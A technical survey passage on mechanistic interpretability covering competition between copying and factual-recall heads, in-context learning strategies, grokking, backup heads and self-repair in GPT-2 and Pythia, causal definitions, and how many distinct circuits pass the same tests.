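GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher logit than the true one on 96% of 10,000 such prompts, and Pythia did so on about 70%. Ortu and colleagues measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 small added directly to the two logits. Several heads in the later layers favoured the copied word. Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against it.

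These two heads favour the fact by attending to the false word in the prompt and lowering its logit, without raising the logit of the true word. The same two heads act as negative name movers in the indirect object task. So the strongest opposition to copying comes from heads that suppress copying, not from recall of the fact.

When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to the false word by five in these two heads, GPT-2 small's share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. When they removed both heads, the share fell below 1%. In Pythia, strengthening three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

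Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them. But GPT-2 small's first choice was correct for just 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. On the others, the model often copied the contradicting answer from the prompt, but it wouldn't have produced the correct one even without the contradiction.

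Dotsinski and colleagues built a cleaner set of prompts, and the main result held. They also tried ending the prompt with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") instead of repeating the sentence. The table gives the number of prompts on which GPT-2 small produced each kind of answer. The last column counts the remaining prompts, and it is zero for the unmodified model because the researchers kept only prompts on which that model gave one of the first two kinds of answer.

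| Prompt | The two heads | Fact | Copied word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Asking a question raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the model, about as much as strengthening the heads did. The last row confirms that the heads suppress copying. Strengthening them removed nearly 2,000 copied answers but added only about 600 factual ones. Most of the rest became a word that was neither the copied answer nor the fact. If the heads had been recalling facts, far more of those answers should have been correct.

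There is also reason to doubt that the other procedure is recall. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 small concern vehicles, computers and electronics, and the product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can get "Honda" by copying it from the product's name, so on those prompts both procedures may be kinds of copying. Strengthening the two heads made the fact win in these categories and in one on the internet and telecoms, but copying still won in all the others.

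Llama 3.1 8B also had to choose between the fact and the copied word, but Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find heads that controlled the outcome. Disabling the head that most favoured copying, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that either Llama spreads the computation over many heads or their method missed the important ones. The method measures each head's direct effect on the logits, so it would miss a head that acts through later layers.

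No single route should be called "the model's algorithm" in this case, because rewording the prompt changes which route's answer the model gives. A description that predicts the answer has to include the routes that raise each word's score, the heads that lower the copied word's score, and the sum of these effects.

### Strategies for learning from a prompt

Copying a word is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a more demanding form in small two-layer transformers.

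Park and colleagues trained their models on sequences generated by Markov chains. A Markov chain generates a sequence of states using a table that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and each model trained on a set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. Every training sequence came from one chain, picked at random, and the model had to predict each next state without being told which chain it was seeing.

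A model can do this in four ways, since there are two kinds of count and two ways to use each. It can count how often each state occurs or how often each state follows each other state. It can then use the counts to work out which training chain is the likely source, which Park and colleagues call retrieval, or treat them as estimates of the probabilities, which they call inference.

With inference from pairs, the estimated probability that state j comes after state i is

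(1 + number of times j has followed i) / (10 + number of times i has occurred)

If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 has followed it 12 times, the estimate is 13/30, or 43%. This method works just as well on a chain that wasn't in the training data. Retrieval from pairs is more accurate on the training chains, because it can use a table learned from many sequences, but it does badly on new chains.

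Two tests distinguished these strategies. Shuffling a sequence destroys information about pairs but preserves the frequency of each state, so it disrupts only strategies that use pairs. To detect retrieval, Park and colleagues gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains.

The dominant strategy depended on the number of chains and the length of training. Models trained on few chains mostly used retrieval, and models trained on many chains ended up using inference. With 64 chains, a model first used inference from single states and then from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly switched to retrieval from pairs. Its predictions for new chains improved greatly and then worsened, a pattern researchers call transient in-context learning. Performance on the training chains changed smoothly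 throughout, so someone monitoring only the training loss could have missed the switch.

Park and colleagues also fitted each model's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies, and the fit was nearly perfect. A good fit isn't surprising with four strategies to combine. It is more impressive that weights fitted only on the training chains also predicted how well the model would do on new chains.

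Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an explanation for why one strategy replaces another. They reduce the choice of strategy to two predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises, and test the explanation on three tasks. In one task, the model sees balls drawn from an urn with replacement and predicts the next ball.

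Suppose the training data came from just two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the model has seen six red balls and four blue. The memorising predictor calculates that the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second, and gives red a probability of 76%. The generalising predictor treats every mixture as equally likely beforehand, and gives red (1 + 6)/(2 + 10), or 58%. If the balls really come from a new urn with 60% red, the memorising predictor gets worse as it sees more balls. After 60 red and 40 blue, it gives red almost exactly 80%.

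Wurgaft and colleagues propose that a trained transformer's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

prediction = s × memorising + (1 − s) × generalising

The weight s is a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated from the compressed size of each one's code and data. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the models' predictions.

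The first term favours memorising, which has the lower loss on the training tasks, and it grows as training goes on. The second term favours generalising, which is simpler because it doesn't need to store the urns. Early in training the second term dominates, so the model generalises. Later the first term can overtake it. Setting η to zero gives the step at which that happens:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

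More urns make the memorising predictor more complex and bring the two predictors' losses closer together. Both effects delay the switch, so N* grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. The switch may never happen if the two losses become nearly equal.

The three constants were enough to fit models from 11 training runs at many stages of training. Over a wider set of experiments, the formula explained 97% of the variance in predictions on a linear regression task and about as much on the urn task. It also predicted the delay in the switch as the number of urns increased, although the last two switches that Wurgaft and colleagues observed departed from the prediction.

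According to the formula, the finished model mixes the two predictors in the same proportion on every prompt, because the weight s depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks, which are both fixed once training stops. The model therefore doesn't select by input, unlike the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained with two cues.

A model could do both, for example by shifting weight towards the generalising predictor when the balls so far fit none of the urns it knows. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, where such a shift would rarely help, so their results can't rule this out. Park and colleagues' results count somewhat against it, since fixed weights from familiar chains predicted performance on unfamiliar ones. But they also found that the dominant strategy can depend on how much of the sequence the model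 has seen, which is a limited form of selection by input.

Both teams mainly modelled what the transformers predict, not how they compute it. A formula that averages two predictors can match the predictions of a network that never computes either one separately. Park and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence from inside their models. They could reconstruct the training chains' probability tables from MLP neurons during the retrieval phase, but not during the phase of inference from pairs. This suggests that the memorised tables develop along with the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model between phases contains two circuits and averages their outputs.

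When the weight s is close to 0 or 1, "the model's algorithm" can reasonably refer to one strategy. For values in between, it has to refer to the weighted average of the two. The rule that sets s describes training, and the trained model doesn't need to compute that rule.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

In the urn experiments, models generalise first and memorise later. Networks that learn modular addition often do the reverse. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs before it learned the Clock. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

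In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain grokking as a competition between two circuits. The model learns the memorising circuit more quickly, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm (the overall size of its weights).

Larger weights reduce the loss by producing larger logits for the right answers, but weight decay penalises them. Efficiency matters because, once both circuits exist, the network can keep the same logits with a smaller penalty by relying more on the efficient one.

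Whether the efficient circuit takes over completely depends on how its logits grow with its norm. Suppose the network needs a margin of 8 on its training examples, and the penalty for a circuit with norm p is p². In a circuit with two layers of weights, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so suppose the generalising circuit contributes 4p² to the margin and the memorising circuit 2p². Supplying the whole margin then incurs a penalty of 2 with the generalising circuit alone and 4 with the memorising circuit alone. If each supplies half, the penalty is 1 + 2 = 3, so the penalty is lowest when the memorising circuit is dropped.

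The outcome changes if the contributions are 4p and 2p, as they might be with a single layer of weights. The weight penalty is then 4 for the generalising circuit alone and 16 for the memorising circuit alone, but only 3.2 if the first supplies 6.4 and the second 1.6, so the network does best to keep both. This made-up example shows that a more efficient circuit doesn't always take over. A takeover is more likely in a transformer, which multiplies its input by several layers of weights.

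Varma and colleagues hypothesise that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every example, while the generalising circuit does not lose efficiency. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. In the two-layer example, suppose the memorising circuit contributes 400p²/D with D training examples. The critical size is then 100. With 50 examples, the weight penalty is 1 for memorising and 2 for generalising. With 200 examples, it is 4 for memorising and still 2 for generalising.

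Above the critical size, the network should memorise at first and generalise later, which is ordinary grokking. Below it, even a network that already generalises should go back to memorising if training continues. Varma and colleagues observed this regression, from perfect to low accuracy on new examples, and named it ungrokking. Ungrokking is good evidence for their account because it would be hard to explain if training were just slow to find the general solution.

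Close to the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage. Varma and colleagues found that networks could then improve late but reach only partial accuracy on new examples, which they call semi-grokking. A network that keeps both circuits could behave like this. On training examples, both circuits would raise the right answer's score, and their effects would add. On a new example, the memorising circuit has no stored answer, so its output could compete with the generalising circuit's. But a network with one half-formed generalising circuit could also have partial accuracy. A researcher would need to remove each circuit and measure the margins to tell these cases apart.

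Well above or below the critical size, "the network's algorithm" refers to one circuit once training has settled. During the transition, and perhaps permanently near the critical size, it refers to the sum of both circuits. Efficiency explains which circuit survives. Like the weighting rule for the urns, it describes training, not a step the network carries out.

The two theories predict different final strategies because they apply to different situations. In grokking, both circuits can fit the training examples perfectly, so the more efficient one eventually dominates. With the urns, the memorising predictor fits the training tasks better than the generalising one, and with enough training that advantage can outweigh its greater complexity. In both theories, more varied training data makes memorising more demanding.

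Larger networks seem to penalise complexity less. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the MLPs reduced the fitted penalty and led to more memorising. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared. A small network can therefore learn a general strategy from the same training data that a larger one memorises.

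## Backup components that act when others are removed

If researchers remove a component and the model still gives the right answer, the component may have been doing nothing, or another component may have taken over its function. In the second case, we need to distinguish the mechanism that normally produces the answer from the backup that produces it after the removal. The best-documented example comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect object task.

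### Name movers and their backups

On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit that Wang and colleagues propose works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last token, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
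3. Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues used *path patching* to identify the name movers. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits, so no other head received the change. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. Each also passed a copying test on more than 95% of names, compared with under 20% for a typical head.

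When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effect "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied "John".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used their own prompts to measure how the backups take over. Removing the name movers lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29 but raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had helped to preserve the answer.

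The backups already contribute 0.57 in normal running, so they supplement the name movers all the time and are only partly a reserve. A head is a backup only relative to a particular task, and on other text the same heads can be the main route. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found cases where the backup heads copy names in an undamaged model.

### How much a model repairs

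Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. The kind of compensation depended on the depth of the removed layer. When an earlier attention layer was removed, later attention layers did much of the compensating. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the top answer's score less than usual.

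Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. The average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of what happens on a particular prompt.

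### Normalisation and changed behaviour

Some self-repair needs no other component to do anything different. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A useful head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. If no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

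change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model repairs 0.6, normalisation contributes about 0.3 by the first figure and at most about 0.18 by the second. Rushing and Nanda treat the estimate as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

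In measurements from 2026, normalisation accounts for less of the compensation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL on the indirect object task. These heads do the same job as the name movers. The rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in other components' contributions and 0.32 from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to output but lowered it less after the removal. That leaves about 0.14, or 14%, for normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed in GPT-2 small, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attribute at most 4.5% of the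 responses they checked to normalisation.

I suspect that much of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 results comes from the choice of score. Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, while Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between two. Rescaling multiplies whichever score is measured, so it has less effect on a smaller one. With a margin of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the example above gives 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, and normalisation repairs only about a tenth of the loss. Most of the repair to the margin between the two names comes from components that change what they do.

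Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models of different sizes. They removed enough retrieval heads to take away roughly the same direct contribution from each model, then repeated the test while holding the strongest backups, or the backups and the suppressors, at their normal outputs. Three of the models show the range:

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
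|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up for slightly more than the researchers removed, while the largest lost about two-thirds of the removed contribution. One reason is that suppressors in the small model normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so weakening them can restore more of the lead. Pythia-12B still has working backups, since holding them fixed makes the damage worse. But near-complete repair in GPT-2 small is poor evidence about repair in much larger models.

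### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because some components always counteract others, and removing a component ends that opposition to it. On this account, self-repair is not a reaction to damage.

They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value it would have on the opposite statement. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Most of the components they tested instead followed a line:

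contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the indirect object task followed such a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but I don't think it shows that backups are only released opposition. Suppose a head's contribution is 2 − 2λ. It contributes nothing in normal running and 2 once the signal has gone, which is exactly what people mean by a backup, and it fits the line perfectly with γ = −2. The eight backups in GPT-2 small already favour the correct name before anyone removes anything, so on that measure they have no net opposition to release. (Gong and colleagues measured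 direct effects and Ahmad and colleagues total effects, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

Opposition does seem to be common when a model runs normally, though. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's output in five of seven model families. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it could make the next layer push in the direction of the missing output. Compensation could therefore be a side effect of ordinary correction between layers, but this can't explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern.

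### Causes that make no difference

Backups also create a puzzle about what it means to explain an output:

1. A component is part of the mechanism behind an output only if it helped to cause that output.
2. Something is a cause of an effect only if the effect would not have occurred without it.
3. Without its name movers, GPT-2 small would still have preferred "Mary".
4. Therefore, the name movers are not part of the mechanism behind its preference for "Mary".

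The conclusion is hard to accept, since the name movers are the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the intact model.

One response is to make the effect in premise 3 more precise. Gong and colleagues measured a margin of 2.29 after removing the name movers, so if the effect is "the margin is above 2.5", it wouldn't have occurred without them. Mueller (2024) recounts in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the philosopher David Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he extended causation to influence on *how* an event occurs. But on this approach the name movers look like a very minor cause, and if the backup were perfect, they would have no influence at all.

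Philosophers have worked mostly on premise 2, which fails in two kinds of case. Mueller explains them with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. In *overdetermination*, both rocks arrive together and either would have been enough. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw.

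Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. He adds that removing single components would find the main cause and miss the backup, but if the backup compensates fully, removing either one leaves the output unchanged and the method misses both. He also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, where parallel causes usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups show a mixture of preemption and parallel causes, because the backups contribute alongside the name movers and contribute more when the name movers are removed.

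Lewis answered the problem of preemption by requiring only a chain of dependence between cause and effect. The final output depends on what the name movers wrote to the residual stream, because it would change if that contribution were removed after the backups had run. The contribution depends on the name movers. So the name movers are a cause on Lewis's account, even though the output doesn't depend on them directly.

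However, defining causation by chains of dependence counts too many things as causes. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Each step depends on the one before, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker's survival. Similarly, deleting the name movers makes the backups act, and the backups help to produce "Mary", but it would be strange to say that the deletion caused that output.

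### The Halpern–Pearl definition

*The Hydra Effect* suggests using Joseph Halpern's work on actual causation to decide whether the original component or its replacement is responsible. Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that keeps the idea of difference-making but lets us hold other things fixed. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, X is an actual cause of an effect if:

1. X and the effect both occurred.
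2. There is some set of other variables, W (possibly empty), such that changing X while holding W at its *actual* values would have prevented the effect.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies condition 2.

In the backup version of the two-route example, where everything apart from A and B contributes −1 to the margin, removing A activates B and the answer stays right. But if we hold B at its actual value of zero, removing A brings the margin to −1, so A is an actual cause. Removing B makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed, so B is not an actual cause. This matches the distinction between the mechanism a model uses, here A, and the one it could use, here B.

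Under addition, removing one route leaves a margin of 1 even when we hold the other fixed. Neither is an actual cause alone, but the pair is, and each is part of a cause. (Earlier versions of the definition count each one separately.)

Whether the real name movers count as a cause depends on which components we hold fixed. If W contains only the eight backups, removing the name movers lowers the margin to about 1.7, so "Mary" still wins on average and the name movers don't qualify. If W contains every other component, removing the name movers changes the answer only if their direct contribution is larger than the margin. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues removed enough retrieval heads that the average margin would have been negative if nothing else had changed, yet it stayed positive. On prompts where this happens, the removed heads contain an actual cause of the right answer, even though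 the model still produces that answer without them. Condition 3 may shrink the cause to a smaller set of heads, and there could be several such sets.

The definition applies to one output at a time, so averages can only suggest whether a head is a cause. It also requires a yes-or-no effect, such as the model scoring "Mary" above "John", and a head could be a cause of that effect on one prompt but not on the next.

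### Finding what a single removal misses

Removing sets of components can reveal what a model could use, but as with the completeness test, there are soon too many sets to try. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons. Even an exhaustive search like this can't find a backup outside the chosen group. The result also depends on how components are removed. In one experiment, setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect.

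Gong and colleagues avoid testing most combinations of heads by starting from a known set, such as the name movers. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the known set present and then with it gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs per prompt. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

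Some backups provably cannot be detected without removing another component. For example, suppose the output is A + B − AB, with A and B both equal to 1. Removing or slightly changing either one leaves the output at 1, so each looks exactly like an irrelevant part when tested alone. The output drops to 0 only when both are removed.

The 94% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues had picked out the backups by looking at what grew after the same removal. In twelve further tests, the ranking agreed only weakly with how much each head repaired. The method also needs a known set to start from, and there may be none when the behaviour is overdetermined, because no single removal reveals one. Mueller therefore recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, to see whether they can produce the behaviour, although this can trigger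 pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

Measuring direct effects on the logits takes much less computation than removing components, since one ordinary run gives every component's contribution. Backups can't mask these contributions, because nothing has been removed. But the measurement misses components that work through others. The S-inhibition heads, for example, are essential to the circuit, but they mainly affect where the name movers attend. The measurement can also overrate a component if later layers erase part of what it writes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that researchers had found compensating components only in late layers because they relied on direct effects.

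**Holding other components fixed** comes closest to the Halpern–Pearl test. It requires one saved normal run and one further run for each group of components. It can reveal responses that are hidden when changes are added together. In Pythia-12B, the attention heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits, but holding the strongest backups fixed increased the damage by 0.30. However, the researcher has to choose which components to hold, and a backup outside that group can still respond. Later components may also behave abnormally because the name movers are gone while the backups act as if they were still there, a combination that is unnatural for the model. In Pythia-2.8B, holding the backups and suppressors fixed made the margin fall by 1.77, twice the contribution that the researchers had removed, so the size of the fall can't be used as a measure of the removed heads' importance.

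Removal experiments have another limit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish backup components, which matter mainly after damage, from separate circuits that can each support the same task in an undamaged model.

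## Many circuits that pass the same tests

Researchers have found many circuits that can each perform the same task without the rest of the model. They disagree about whether these circuits run different algorithms or are different samples of the same algorithm.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 got every answer right.

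They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. A reading is valid if every gate's value follows from the values of the gates that feed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

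Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They listed 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT, and tested two of them by hand. For each of the two, they looked for neurons whose activity could represent the formula's intermediate steps. They swapped those neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

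Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense.

The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. A perfect circuit with one extra edge that changes nothing counts as another perfect circuit, and XOR has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few chances to catch a wrong interpretation. The two formulas are harder to dismiss, because they gave the right outputs and also passed an intervention test.

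Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, probably because it left less spare capacity for each gate.

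A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly related to uniqueness. Simplifying the task reduced the networks to a single causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

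In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small. They use the term *sheaf* for a circuit that contributes to a task and can also perform it alone, with every other edge set to zero. Most circuit tests use mean or resample ablation, which can leave useful information in the rest of the model. Setting the other edges to zero removes that information.

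Their method learns which edges to keep. It rewards accuracy and penalises size and each edge reused from an earlier sheaf. On the indirect object task, it found two sheaves, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Both got 100% of the sentences right. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, a structural overlap of 4.1%. Pairs of sheaves for other standard tasks had overlaps of 5–11%. The overlap in heads and MLPs was much higher, so the sheaves differ mainly in how they connect the same components.

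Another of Chen and colleagues' measurements is evidence against treating A and B as independent routes. When they removed all of A's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, so if B were a separate route, the model should have been able to use it. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other edges in the model interfere with it. Chen and colleagues treat the low score as a sign that A is complete, but it also means that A and B don't behave like the two redundant routes in the earlier example, where the model still answered correctly after losing one.

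They then collected 20 sheaves, which had only 11 edges in common out of 7,382. Without the overlap penalty, the figure was 20 out of 6,560. Both overlaps are small, but 20 random sets of edges of the same size would almost certainly have none in common. With only the 11 shared edges, the model still got more than 90% of the sentences right. Structural overlap counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even when the most important edges are always the same.

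### The three-edge chain

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest set that still works, and found three that reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. These three edges form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and finally to the output.

This head is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, so in the intact model it lowers the right answer's score. Alone, it could plausibly produce the right answer by lowering the wrong name's score more, though Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. The sheaf keeps the input that determines what the head copies but sets to zero the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head should attend equally to every earlier token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to would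 lower John's more and leave Mary ahead.

If this is correct, the sheaf picks the name that occurs less often, using a head that opposes the right answer when the model runs normally. In that case, a circuit can pass a strict test by following a procedure that the intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
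| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the full model evidently doesn't need it. Removing a second edge should then do little further harm, yet it lowers accuracy by 68 percentage points. The edges may matter outside the chain, since the head also feeds the last layer and changing the first MLP's input affects every component that uses its output. Accuracy also falls well below 50%, so the model usually prefers the wrong name, whereas losing the information about which name to choose should leave it guessing. Setting edges to zero may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The margins after each removal would help explain these results, because accuracy can stay near 100% while the margin shrinks almost to zero.

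Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable. When they split the task by which name comes first, their search found accurate sheaves without the three edges. The edges did look essential in two other experiments. Removing all three from sheaves already found lowered average accuracy to 52%, and when they prohibited the edges during the search, it found no sheaf that got more than 80% right on the full task.

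But splitting the task also makes it easier. In one half, the answer is always the first name, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for the first half can copy the first name without tracking which name occurs twice. The new sheaves may therefore perform different, simpler tasks.

### How strict the test is

The number of circuits that pass depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to match. Chen and colleagues used a second search method, Edge Pruning, with two targets. When circuits only had to do well on the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.064. When they had to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. On a task about completing Python documentation, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

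Chen and colleagues think the stricter target makes circuits look more stable by forcing them to keep edges irrelevant to the task. Some of the extra overlap probably does come from such edges. But a circuit can rank "Mary" above "John" while getting the rest of the distribution badly wrong, which makes it a poor candidate for the model's mechanism. The stricter target ruled out more explanations, as did requiring the XOR networks to learn several gates, but it didn't rule out all of them, since some pairs of circuits under it still shared only a third of their edges.

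The circuit found also depends on arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, a widely used method, goes backwards through the model and removes each edge that has little effect. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visits the heads within a layer, they got circuits that had only 174 edges in common out of 608. The order should make no difference, because those heads run in parallel.

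Two circuits can pass the same test without being equally good. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the one with the higher faithfulness score often does worse on new examples. In one set of circuits, the rate of these ranking errors was 24.4% under resample ablation and 46.2% under mean ablation.

### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt. A circuit's output is then a sum, and different sets of numbers can have the same sum, as 1 + 6 and 3 + 4 do. If we round the outputs to a grid, two circuits must land on the same grid point whenever there are more circuits than points:

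C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E. B is the largest amount any edge adds, δ is the grid spacing, and D is the number of output scores to match across all prompts. A stronger version of the condition guarantees two matching circuits with low overlap. If their outputs are also close enough to the full model's, both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

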